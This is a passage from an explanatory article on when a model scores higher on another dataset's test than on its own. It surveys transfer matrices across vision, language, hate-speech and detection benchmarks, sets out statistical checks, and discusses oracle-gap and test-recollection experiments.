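| MSRC | 45.0 | 78.4 | 57% |
| Caltech-101 | 46.7 | 99.6 | 47% |
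| LabelMe | 12.3 | 26.6 | 46% |

Models trained on other datasets scored far higher on Caltech-101 than on PASCAL, but Caltech-101's native score is higher still, so its ratio is low. The formula measures how well other training data can replace a dataset's own, which a sleep clinic without labelled recordings needs to know. The plain column average, together with the score for guessing and the ceiling, is more useful for finding out whether a test set is too easy to separate models.

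### Question answering and common sense

In language tasks, most models score well below their own dataset's result when tested on another dataset. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained the language model BERT on five datasets of questions to be answered from a passage. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. The model trained on QuAC scored 33.3 on QuAC, 39.4 on SQuAD and 33.8 on Natural Questions, which contradicts the paper's statement that all models lose performance on other datasets. The higher score on SQuAD is more than eight standard errors above the QuAC score, but the one on Natural Questions is only about half a standard error above it.

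Even so, the QuAC model did poorly on SQuAD. Its score of 39.4 was the lowest of the five models' scores there, and it was also below the 49.5 of a simple baseline trained on SQuAD without access to the questions. The baseline scored that high mostly because many SQuAD questions have no answer in the passage, and a model gets credit for predicting that there is none.

The native score was low partly because Sen and Saffari removed the earlier turns from QuAC's conversations, to treat all five datasets alike. A question in QuAC may depend on those turns. BERT had reached 54.4 on QuAC in earlier work that used the full dataset, well above the 39.4 on SQuAD. The higher transfer score therefore reflects the removal of QuAC's earlier turns more than any property of SQuAD.

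SQuAD seems to be the easiest of the five. Models trained on the other datasets average 48.7 on it, compared with 20.7 on QuAC. Sen and Saffari also counted how many of the five models answered each question correctly, a finer measure than an average. In both SQuAD and Natural Questions, more than half of the questions were answered correctly by at least three models. Among answerable questions, models did better when the question shared more words with the passage, so word matching probably explains some of the ease.

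In *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, Kejriwal and Shen (2020) found no model that scored higher on another dataset than on its own. They trained models based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on five multiple-choice commonsense benchmarks. Each of the 20 transfer scores was lower than both the model's score on its own benchmark and the score of the model trained on the target benchmark. The model trained on PIQA, a test about everyday objects, came closest to matching its own score elsewhere, with 75.6 percent on PIQA and 70 percent or less on the other benchmarks. Kejriwal and Shen note that their formula for performance loss could give a negative result, but they never observed one.

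Column averages also need to be compared with the score from guessing. Outside models average 67 percent on aNLI, which has two choices per question, and 57 percent on HellaSwag, which has four, so guessing would score 50 percent and 25 percent. The models gained about 34 percent of the possible improvement over guessing on aNLI and 42 percent on HellaSwag, so by this measure they did better on HellaSwag.

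### Textual inference

The clearest language cases come from textual inference, the task that SNLI tests. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of the language model T5 on four datasets: MultiNLI; WANLI, which people and a language model wrote together; ANLI, a set of difficult items collected by using models as opponents; and GNLI, which is synthetic. The GNLI test set used here has 490 items labeled by human annotators.

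Accuracy for the largest version, with 11 billion parameters, was as follows, with native scores in bold:

| Trained on | MultiNLI | ANLI | WANLI | GNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | **92.1** | 55.4 | 65.9 | 83.3 |
| ANLI | 90.0 | **73.4** | 67.0 | 82.9 |
| WANLI | 84.6 | 60.0 | **86.5** | 81.8 |
| GNLI | 91.8 | 57.9 | 65.4 | **82.7** |

The model trained on ANLI scored 16.6 points higher on MultiNLI's test than on ANLI's own, and 9.5 points higher on GNLI's. The model trained on GNLI scored 9.1 points higher on MultiNLI's test than on GNLI's. The two smaller versions of T5 show the same pattern, while models trained on MultiNLI or WANLI never scored higher on another dataset's test than on their own. The model trained on MultiNLI scored highest on MultiNLI's test, but only 0.3 points above the model trained on GNLI.

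These results also show more directly how well each test separates stronger models from weaker ones. Among models trained on ANLI, the 11-billion-parameter version beats the 770-million-parameter version by 9.8 points on ANLI but by only 3.1 points on MultiNLI. If the larger model had improved its odds of success by the same factor on both tests, its lead on MultiNLI would have been about 4.4 points. Most of the difference between the two leads therefore arises because score differences shrink near the top of any scale. The second warning sign points to MultiNLI, which Vania and colleagues had already flagged by analysing individual test items.

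The second sign, a higher score on another dataset's test than on a model's own, can also miss an easy dataset. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) reports that six models always scored lower on another dataset's test than on their own, by an average of 24.9 points. SNLI should have been easy for models trained on MultiNLI, because its sentences are simpler and BERT scores 90.4 percent when trained and tested on SNLI, compared with 84.0 percent for MultiNLI. But the BERT model trained on MultiNLI scored only 80.4 percent on SNLI, and the other five models scored between 7.9 and 11.1 points lower on SNLI than on MultiNLI.

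One possible reason, raised in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, is that the two datasets contain different accidental cues. A model trained on MultiNLI has had less chance to learn the habits of SNLI's crowd workers that the hypothesis-only classifier exploited. A transfer matrix is therefore good at finding test sets that are easy for all models but poor at finding those with shortcuts specific to their own dataset, which a shallow baseline detects better.

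### Hate speech

Hate speech detection has many datasets, and researchers disagree about what counts as hateful, so scores should drop considerably from one dataset to another. In *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets*, Jaf and Barakat (2024) balanced ten datasets so that each had equal numbers of hateful and other posts, then trained a BERT-based classifier on each. Of the 90 transfer scores, 84 are below native. The other six come from two training sets, which the table labels by each dataset's first author. The standard errors assume that each test set is one fifth of its balanced dataset, the share that Jaf and Barakat set aside.

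| Trained on | Native F1 | Tested on | Transfer F1 | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen B (Reddit) | 0.740 | Salminen | 0.808 | 2.8 |
| Vidgen B | 0.740 | Davidson | 0.782 | 2.1 |
| Vidgen B | 0.740 | Qian | 0.756 | 0.9 |
| Vidgen B | 0.740 | Gibert | 0.752 | 0.6 |
| Qian (Gab) | 0.817 | Davidson | 0.821 | 0.2 |
| Qian | 0.817 | Salminen | 0.820 | 0.1 |

Only the first of these is reasonably strong evidence. The second barely exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and it is one of several leads selected from a large matrix after the fact. Still, Davidson and Salminen have the two highest column averages, 0.662 and 0.651, so they are probably easier than the other datasets.

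Some of the drops may also be misleading. The classifier trained on a dataset by Gomez scored as low as 0.253, below the 0.333 it would get by giving every post the same label. Jaf and Barakat list 112,787 hateful posts for that dataset in one table and 25,263 in another, so the two labels may have been swapped.

*Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) compared 12 datasets from Twitter and found that models usually did best on the dataset they had trained on. An exception was BERT trained on HTPO, a set of tweets about candidates in the 2020 US election. Its macro-F1 was 73.5 on HTPO's own test set, 78.1 on AHSD and 77.5 on MHS. HTPO's test set contains only 59 hateful tweets, so a few more or fewer correct answers could change the first score by a couple of points. But AHSD is the Davidson dataset under another name, so two studies that prepared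 the data differently have both found models that scored higher on it than on their own test sets.

### How common the higher scores are

The six studies with complete matrices contain 316 transfer scores, of which 37, or 12 percent, are above native:

| Study | Transfer scores | Above native | Where most of them occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torralba and Efros | 120 | 18 | Caltech-101 and MSRC (16) |
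| Sen and Saffari | 20 | 2 | SQuAD and Natural Questions |
| Kejriwal and Shen | 20 | 0 | |
| *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* | 30 | 0 | |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 36 | 11 | MultiNLI (6) |
| Jaf and Barakat | 90 | 6 | Davidson and Salminen (4) |

The percentage itself means little, because the studies used datasets chosen for different reasons and the scores within a matrix are not independent. It is more informative that most of the higher scores are on test sets where outside models generally do well, which supports treating them as a sign of an easy test. But they also tend to come from models with low native scores. QuAC and ANLI have the lowest native scores in their matrices, and Vidgen B has the second lowest. A model can score higher on another dataset's test because that test is easy or because its own is hard. The column average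 helps distinguish these explanations, since an easy test set should be easy for most of the outside models, not just one.

### Results from 2026

Recent studies of detectors for AI-generated material have produced two borderline cases. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable properties of text, such as readability and word variety. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, their best F1 score was 97.3 on PAN CLEF, which contains much fiction, and 80.3 on COLING, which takes its human texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Models trained on COLING scored between 78.1 and 82.8 on PAN CLEF, so several did slightly better there than on COLING.

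Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING is the harder dataset because its machine texts are closer to ordinary informational prose. This is plausible, but models trained on COLING still score at least 14 points lower on PAN CLEF than the best model trained on PAN CLEF. Much of what makes PAN CLEF easy must therefore be something a model learns only from PAN CLEF itself. The classifier analysis fits this, since the most influential properties differed markedly between the two datasets.

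The other case is AI-generated music. Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) present *Echoes*, a dataset that pairs 300 human recordings with 4,468 generated tracks designed to resemble them. The tracks come from 12 music generators. The researchers trained the same simple detector on Echoes and on three older datasets. The scores are *equal error rates*, the error rate at the setting where a detector misses generated music as often as it wrongly flags human music, so lower is better.

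| Trained on | AIME | SONICS | FakeMusicCaps | Echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | **9.9** | 18.7 | 20.0 | 30.7 |
| SONICS | 24.9 | **4.8** | 36.0 | 31.0 |
| FakeMusicCaps | 30.0 | 38.7 | **9.2** | 42.3 |
| Echoes | 23.1 | 15.2 | 25.1 | **15.3** |

The detector trained on Echoes had an error rate of 15.24 percent on SONICS and 15.32 percent on Echoes itself. This difference is too small to be meaningful, since results on SONICS varied by about 1.5 points between random splits of the data. In the other 11 cross-dataset tests, detectors did clearly worse than on their own datasets. SONICS has clips from only two generators, and the detector trained on it has an error rate of just 4.8 percent there, but detectors trained on AIME and FakeMusicCaps still did badly on it.

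Echoes is the opposite of Caltech-101. It has the highest native error rate, but the detector trained on it has the lowest average error on the other datasets. Pascu and colleagues take the high native error rate as a sign that Echoes has fewer shortcuts to exploit. A high error rate alone would be weak evidence for that, because wrong labels could also cause it, but wrong labels would not explain why the detector transfers so well. Its average error is only modestly lower, though, at 21.1 percent compared with 23.1 percent for the detector trained on AIME, which does better on FakeMusicCaps.

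Models that imitate the people who chat with AI systems provide a close modern parallel to Caltech-101. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) compares such models by *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. On every test set, the model trained on the same dataset does best. The model trained on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an AI assistant, has a perplexity of 4.53 on its own test set, while the other models' native scores lie between 5.43 and 7.33. Yet it is the worst model on every other dataset, so choosing the model with the lowest native perplexity would mean choosing the one that transfers worst. The paper cautions that the low native score may simply mean that HH-RLHF's conversations are predictable.

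## Other reasons for a higher transfer score, and how to check them

When a model scores higher on another dataset's test than on its own, the other test may be easy, but several other causes can produce the same result. A simple formula helps to separate them, as an illustration rather than a law:

log-odds of the score = strength of the training set + easiness of the test set + bonus for matching

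The log-odds of a score s are ln(s / (1 − s)). The bonus applies only when the training and test data come from the same dataset. A model's native and transfer scores share a training set, so its strength cancels out when the two are compared. The transfer score is therefore higher whenever the other test is easier by more than the bonus.

Anna scored 70 on her own fractions exam and 90 on Ben's, and Ben scored 95 on his own. If Ben scores 60 on Anna's exam, the four scores fit the formula when taking Ben's exam multiplies any pupil's odds by 7 and having studied the matching book multiplies them by 1.8. When Anna switches to Ben's exam, her odds are multiplied by 7 and divided by 1.8, so they rise about 3.9-fold, from 2.3 to 9.

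This calculation depends only on the difference in easiness between the two exams. Anna would get the same scores if Ben's exam were ordinary and hers were unusually hard or had many errors in its answer key.

### Why log-odds work better than percentage points

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 image networks on 12 datasets of differing difficulty. It treated the effects of model and dataset as additive in log-odds, because the meaning of a one-point gain depends on the starting accuracy. Going from 50 to 51 percent raises the odds of a correct answer by 4 percent, while going from 98 to 99 doubles them. On an easy test, the benefit of training on matching data can therefore look small when measured in percentage points.

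The formula can also be fitted to real results, such as the error rates of the four music detectors that Pascu and colleagues trained. The table shows how much each test set changes the odds of a correct decision, relative to the average of the four test sets, and how much training on matching data changes those odds.

| Dataset | Effect of the test set | Effect of matching training data |
|---|---|---|
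| AIME | × 1.2 | × 2.1 |
| SONICS | × 1.2 | × 6.6 |
| FakeMusicCaps | × 0.9 | × 6.8 |
| Echoes | × 0.8 | × 2.0 |

By this estimate, the SONICS detector has an error rate of only 4.8 percent on its own test mainly because its training data match that test, which is barely easier than average for other detectors. The fit is imperfect, since it predicts an error rate of 18.9 percent for the Echoes detector on SONICS and the actual rate is 15.2 percent.

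One reason is that the bonus varies with how closely a foreign dataset resembles the training data. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that language models generalize less well as the gap in difficulty between training and test items grows, whether the test items are easier or harder. For models that imitate users of AI systems, *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* finds that the loss from using another dataset's model correlates strongly with how easily a simple classifier can tell the two datasets apart. Such a classifier takes little compute, so it can be used to estimate the bonus before anyone trains a model to imitate users.

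### Different class balance

Many transfer studies report F1, which depends heavily on the share of positive cases. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, use the example of a classifier that catches 80 percent of positives and raises false alarms on 10 percent of negatives. In terms of caught positives (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed positives (FN), its score is

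F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

On 1,000 cases, the results are as follows:

| | Half are positive | One tenth are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Caught positives | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 |
| False alarms | 50 of 500 | 90 of 900 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The classifier gets the same share of positives right in both tests, and the same share of negatives. But the test with more positives looks much easier by F1 and slightly harder by accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares, doesn't change. Macro-F1 falls from 0.85 to 0.76, so averaging F1 over the two classes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

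The check is to compare both tests at the same class balance. An evaluator can draw equal proportions from each, or reweight the false alarms as *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes. If π is the actual share of positives and π₀ the share chosen for the comparison, the weight is

w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

For the test where one tenth of the examples are positive, a reference share of one half gives a w of 1/9. The 90 false alarms then count as 10, and F1 becomes 160/190, or 0.84. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses this calibrated F1 to compare labels with very different frequencies.

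Class balance probably explains one published case of a higher transfer score. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about 10 percent of them toxic. They tested it on tweets, of which 41 percent were offensive. One version, trained without the harmless comments on Wikipedia-specific topics, had a macro-F1 of 0.91 on the tweets and 0.89 on Wikipedia.

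The published accuracy for each class implies that this version catches about 83 percent of the offensive tweets and wrongly flags 3 percent of the normal ones. If the proportion of offensive tweets matched Wikipedia's proportion of toxic comments, the same rates would give a macro-F1 of about 0.88 on the tweets, and the transfer score would no longer be higher than the native one.

The mix of tweets within the positive class also affects the score. The classifier catches 96 percent of the tweets labelled abusive but only 30 percent of those labelled sexist, and abusive tweets make up 72 percent of the offensive ones. If the four kinds of offensive tweet were equally common, the classifier would catch 58 percent of them instead of 83 percent.

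Precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, is even more sensitive to class balance. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector with a precision of 0.91 on data with 82 percent positives and 0.183 on data with 10.5 percent. The precision calculated for the second dataset from the detector's hit and false-alarm rates is 0.177, so class balance accounts for almost the whole drop. Average precision also depends on class balance. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, it falls from 0.88 to 0.35 when the share of positives drops from 50 to 1 percent, while the AUC stays at 0.87.

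### Different numbers of classes

Guessing scores higher on a test with fewer answer choices. If a model scores 70 percent on its own four-choice test and 75 percent on a two-choice transfer set, the higher score is the weaker result. Guessing would score 25 percent on the first test and 50 percent on the second, so the model achieves 60 percent of the possible improvement over guessing on its own test and 50 percent on the transfer set.

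For classification with several classes, macro recall is the average share of each class that a model gets right. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that this measure doesn't change with class balance and that any form of guessing scores 1/n for n classes. Macro-F1 does change with class balance, and its score for guessing depends on how often the guesser picks each class. Macro recall still has to be rescaled when the tests have different numbers of classes. Where possible, it is simpler to merge labels until both tests have the same ones.

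### An unusually hard native test

Once the scores are comparable, the next check is to train a second model on the transfer set's own training data and test it there. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, argue that studies of transfer need this score as well as the first model's score on its own test. Suppose the first model scores 70 on its own test and 85 on the transfer test. If the second model scores 90 on the transfer test, that test is probably easier, and the first model scored five points lower there because it lacked matching training data. If the second model scores only 80, the first model's training data seem to be better than the transfer set's, and the tests may differ less in difficulty than the 15-point rise suggests.

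Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts between domains, such as from book reviews to airline reviews, in seven language tasks. When they trained a model on one domain and tested it on another, its transfer score usually tracked the score of a model trained on the second domain. The average rank correlation between these scores was at least 0.68 in five of the seven tasks, while the transfer score's correlation with the model's score on its own domain never exceeded 0.31. A test's difficulty therefore often predicts a transfer score better than the model's score on its own domain does.

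The score of a model trained on the transfer set also depends on the quality of that set's training data and on the matching bonus, and the matching bonus accounts for most of why SONICS looks easy. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) describes a model trained on another dataset that scored higher on the Basile dataset's test than the model trained on Basile itself. The researchers who trained the higher-scoring model credited its larger training set and better annotation.

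Column averages over several training sets are better evidence, as long as they leave out the models trained on either of the two datasets. Hosseini and colleagues' results for textual inference allow this check. Their largest model trained on ANLI scored higher on MultiNLI than on ANLI. The models trained on WANLI and GNLI did too, averaging 88 percent on MultiNLI and 59 percent on ANLI, so MultiNLI is clearly the easier test.

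Scores on other test sets can show whether the native test is unusually hard or the transfer test is unusually easy. Models trained on other datasets score about 66 percent on WANLI and 83 percent on GNLI, so ANLI is the hardest of the four and MultiNLI the easiest. The ANLI model therefore scores 16.6 points higher on the transfer test both because its native test is hard and because the transfer test is easy.

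### Wrong labels in the native test

A test can have a low column average because it is hard or because many of its labels are wrong. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of the items in a two-class test, but 15 percent of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. Its measured score is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. If the model scores 85 percent on a transfer set with correct labels, that set appears easier, although the model makes more real mistakes there.

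To check whether wrong labels explain the higher score, people should relabel a random sample from each test without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. Relabelling only the model's failures would miss cases where the model happened to match a wrong label, and those cases raise its score.

The pattern of models' answers can suggest which test images to check. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured how uncertain their combined predictions were for each test image. High uncertainty often meant an unusual image, such as a plane without visible wings. When the networks confidently agreed on an answer that contradicted the label, the label was sometimes wrong. In other cases the networks had all used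 the same misleading cue, such as a background of sea that made them mistake a plane for a ship. A person still has to look at the image to tell these cases apart.

### Small samples

The native and transfer tests contain different items, so their sampling errors don't cancel out as they do when two models are tested on the same items. The unpaired formula therefore gives the correct standard error for the difference between two accuracy scores. For F1, resampling the items gives the standard error. If a model gets 40 of 50 native test items right, the Wilson interval for its score runs from 67 to 89 percent, so a transfer score of 85 percent would not be surprising.

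The number of independent cases may be much smaller than the number of items. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 700 segments of data from ten people, where a classifier's majority decision is right for seven of the ten. The 95 percent interval for that result runs from 35 to 93 percent.

Large matrices also produce some high transfer scores by luck. A lead would have to reach about 3.5 standard errors to keep the risk of any false positive in 90 comparisons near 5 percent. The largest lead in Jaf and Barakat's hate speech matrix was 2.8 standard errors. The 3.5 threshold is too strict for their data, because most of the 90 scores were far from tied, but the lead still needs confirmation on new items. Retraining the model with several random seeds would also show how much its scores vary between runs.

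### Leaked items and shared shortcuts

A transfer score can be too high because some of the transfer set's test items were in the model's training data. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) examines such duplicates in models that rate image captions. Removing them and retraining is the direct check, but it costs training data. The alternative is *cross-fitting*, which works as follows:

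1. Divide the images in the training set into five groups.
2. Train five models, leaving out a different group each time.
3. For each duplicated item, compare the model that never saw its image with each of the four that did.

The average difference measures how much a model's score rises from having seen the items. On duplicated items, it was a few points for a simple linear model and several times that for neural networks.

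Cross-fitting can't detect test data that leaked into a language model's pretraining data. If all the models in a matrix share the same pretraining, the leak can raise the whole column of scores and look exactly like an easy test. Newly written items would be a better check in that case.

Leaks can also hide how easy a transfer set is by raising the native score. Yin and Zubiaga describe two hate speech models whose native scores were too high. One used the test data when extracting features. For the other, posts were duplicated before being split into training and test sets, so copies of the same post could appear in both.

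Two datasets can share a shortcut even if they have no items in common. Yin and Zubiaga note that models trained on the Founta and Zampieri datasets do well on each other's tests. Earlier researchers attributed this partly to the similar search terms used to collect the tweets. If certain words mark offensive posts in both datasets, and do so more reliably in the transfer set, a model that relies on those words will score higher there.

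To test for a shared cue, an evaluator can train a shallow baseline on the native dataset and score it on both the native test and the transfer set. A baseline that does well only when trained on the transfer set's own data is using a cue that the full model had no chance to learn. If the baseline trained on native data also scores higher on the transfer set, a shared cue is a likely explanation. To confirm it, the evaluator can remove the cue from both tests and check whether the full model still scores higher on the transfer set.

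### The order of the checks

Checks that need no new training or labelling are a sensible place to start, especially because they can change the scores that later checks use. For example, column averages of F1 are misleading if the test sets differ in class balance.

1. Recalculate both scores at the same class balance and adjust for guessing.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference in scores, allowing for grouped items and the number of comparisons.
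3. Search for test items from the transfer set in the training data, and remove any duplicates.
4. Compare the two tests' column averages over several other training sets, in log-odds. If no matrix exists, train a model on the transfer set itself as a weaker substitute.
5. Train a shallow baseline on the native dataset and score it on both tests.
6. Relabel a random sample from each test. This comes last because it takes the most human work, but it should come earlier if the native test has a history of labelling errors.

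## Evidence from controlled changes: training on the test set and collecting a new one

Two existing datasets usually differ in many ways at once, so a higher transfer score needs many checks. A controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest as similar as possible. Researchers have done this by training a model on the test set and by building a new test set with the original procedure.

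### The Oracle Performance Gap

A model that has practised on a test's own questions should beat one that has practised on other questions from the same source. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, use the size of this advantage to judge benchmarks. They train one copy of a model on the training set and another copy, the "oracle", on the test set, then score both on the test set. The *Oracle Performance Gap* is

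gap = (oracle's score − score of the copy trained on the training set) / oracle's score

If the oracle scores 80 and the other copy 60, the gap is 25 percent. Chen and colleagues take a large gap as a sign that the benchmark poses a real challenge, and a gap near zero as a sign that it can't distinguish generalization from pattern matching.

They used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school word problems), HeadQA (Spanish medical exams) and DeepScaler, their own collection of mathematics problems. The main experiments used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the successful ones more likely. The last column gives the gap under *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions.

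| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning on training set | Reinforcement learning on test set | Gap | Gap under fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 0.00% | 22.5% |
| MATH | 7B | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% | 34.6% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 1.07% | 4.8% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% | 4.7% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 | −0.77% | 16.5% |
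| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% | 36.0% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 55.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 0.49% | 25.0% |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% | 32.0% |

Training on the test questions with reinforcement learning gave almost no advantage. The advantage also stayed at or below 1.1 percent with another training algorithm, another model (Llama-3-8B) and three more benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks cannot reliably distinguish further progress.

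### What a small gap means

The same benchmarks separate models well, so that conclusion doesn't follow. The larger Qwen model beats the smaller one by 9.4 points on MATH, which would be more than three standard errors even on a test of 500 items. Llama-3-8B scores about 44 percent on MATH, some 30 points below the larger Qwen model, and its Oracle Performance Gap is 0.16 percent. MATH clearly separates these models, although the Oracle Performance Gap is close to zero for all of them.

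Most of the oracles also score well below 100 percent. They still miss 26 and 35 percent of the questions on MATH, and 57 and 65 percent on DeepScaler, so a better model could score much higher. Only GSM8K is close to saturation, which is clear from its high scores even without an oracle.

The oracle is a poor upper bound on what memorization can achieve, although Chen and colleagues describe it as one. It is trained with reinforcement learning, so the model never sees a solution to copy and has to find a correct answer itself before training can reinforce it. With the study's settings, the model writes five answers to each question in each of five passes through the data. If it solves a problem 1 percent of the time, it has only a 22 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer in those 25 attempts. Training also penalizes the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

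Much of the improvement may come from learning how to answer. Before training, the 7B model did worse on HeadQA than the 3B model, so something other than a lack of medical knowledge, perhaps the answer format, probably lowered its score. Reinforcement learning on a tenth of the training set raised its score from 52.2 to 72.9 percent, and the rest added only 2.3 points. A model can learn a format equally well from training or test questions, which would explain the small gap.

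The amount of training data also matters. Chen and colleagues say the gap stayed low when they used less of the training set, but with a tenth of it, the 3B model's gap was 5.7 percent on GSM8K and 6.8 percent on HeadQA.

A small gap shows that the training set prepares a model about as well as the test questions do. Suppose Anna practises with her workbook while a classmate practises with the exam questions and learns only whether each answer is right. If both then get 74 on the exam, the workbook prepared Anna as well as the exam questions prepared her classmate. A better mathematician could still score higher than both of them.

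The supervised fine-tuning results confirm that the gap depends on the training method. By Chen and colleagues' criterion, the same MATH questions are a weak benchmark under reinforcement learning and a challenging one under fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning gaps are not good evidence that a benchmark is challenging either, because seven of the eight fine-tuned oracles failed to beat the untrained model. The 3B model fell from 62.2 to 40.0 percent on MATH after training on the test questions. On HeadQA, the oracles' scores match those of the untrained models to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error or a training run that changed nothing.

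The fine-tuning gaps also depend on what the training set contains. The published gaps come from training on solutions with step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger model. Training on plain question-answer pairs instead would produce gaps of 57 to 81 percent.

### Equal averages and unequal difficulty

Chen and colleagues argue that average scores also hide differences that appear when the questions are sorted by difficulty. They had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate mathematics problems from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest), and trained a separate copy of Qwen on each level. The 7B copies all averaged between 78.6 and 80.1 percent across the five levels. But on level 5 problems, the copy trained on level 5 scored 64 percent, while the copy trained on level 1 scored 52 percent.

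Here, nearly equal averages hide a 12-point difference, but the level-5 copy had practised on those exact problems. On held-out problems, a similar pair of 7B copies scored 52.5 and 50.0 percent on level 5. The held-out scores for individual levels are all multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 problems per level, so the difference is probably one problem. The 3B copies differed more, at 47.5 and 32.5 percent, but their averages differed too (78.5 and 72.0), so the average did not hide the stronger model. Chen and colleagues also used these held-out problems to choose which version of each copy to keep, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

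Another of their experiments changes a mathematical rule in each problem, for instance by putting addition before multiplication. The 7B model trained on MATH scored 74.8 percent on ordinary problems and 41.2 percent on the altered ones. It often got the altered problems wrong because it applied the usual rule. The drop is a reason to doubt that a high MATH score shows flexible reasoning. This concerns the benchmark's validity and has little bearing on whether MATH can rank models.

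### Building the same test again

Researchers can also keep the trained models and replace the test set, to check whether years of tuning models against the same test have inflated their scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected about 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 from the same source as the originals. They matched the mix of search keywords so that, for example, stealth bombers were as common among the new aeroplanes as among the old. One researcher chose candidate images following the original instructions, and another checked them.

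They tested 30 models, and all of them scored lower on the new images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, extended the experiment to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a new test set of 10,000 images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models largely held:

| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
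|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

The CIFAR-10 results lie close to a straight line, new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7. A one-point lead on the original test therefore becomes a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one. This might suggest that the new test separates models much better, but the standard errors grow as well. For two models that score 96 and 97 percent on the original test, the line and the unpaired formula give the following:

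| Test | Expected scores | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 10,000 images | 96.0 and 97.0 | 3.8 |
| New, 2,000 images | 89.5 and 91.2 | 1.8 |
| New, if it had 10,000 images | 89.5 and 91.2 | 4.1 |

With the same number of images, the new test would separate these models only slightly better than the old one. Because it has fewer images, it separates them much less well. Collecting a new test by the same method is a good way to check for inflated scores, but it does little to reduce saturation.

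### Overfitting or harder images?

If the old scores had come from tuning to particular test images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because researchers had tuned them for longer. The line relating new scores to old scores would have a slope below 1. Recht and colleagues found slopes of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, and concluded that overfitting was an unlikely explanation. They add that this test would not detect overfitting that lowered every model's new score equally.

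The slopes are weaker evidence than they look. An easy test compresses score differences, so a slope above 1 is expected when the new test is harder. The *probit* scale, like log-odds, removes much of this effect. It converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 98 percent about 2. On this scale, the best CIFAR-10 model in the table falls from 2.144 to 1.695, and the worst from 1.063 to 0.616. Both lose about 0.45, so the slope is about 1. The later model therefore shows neither the larger loss that overfitting would predict nor the greater robustness that the raw percentages suggest.

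Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a pattern could arise. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected accuracy is

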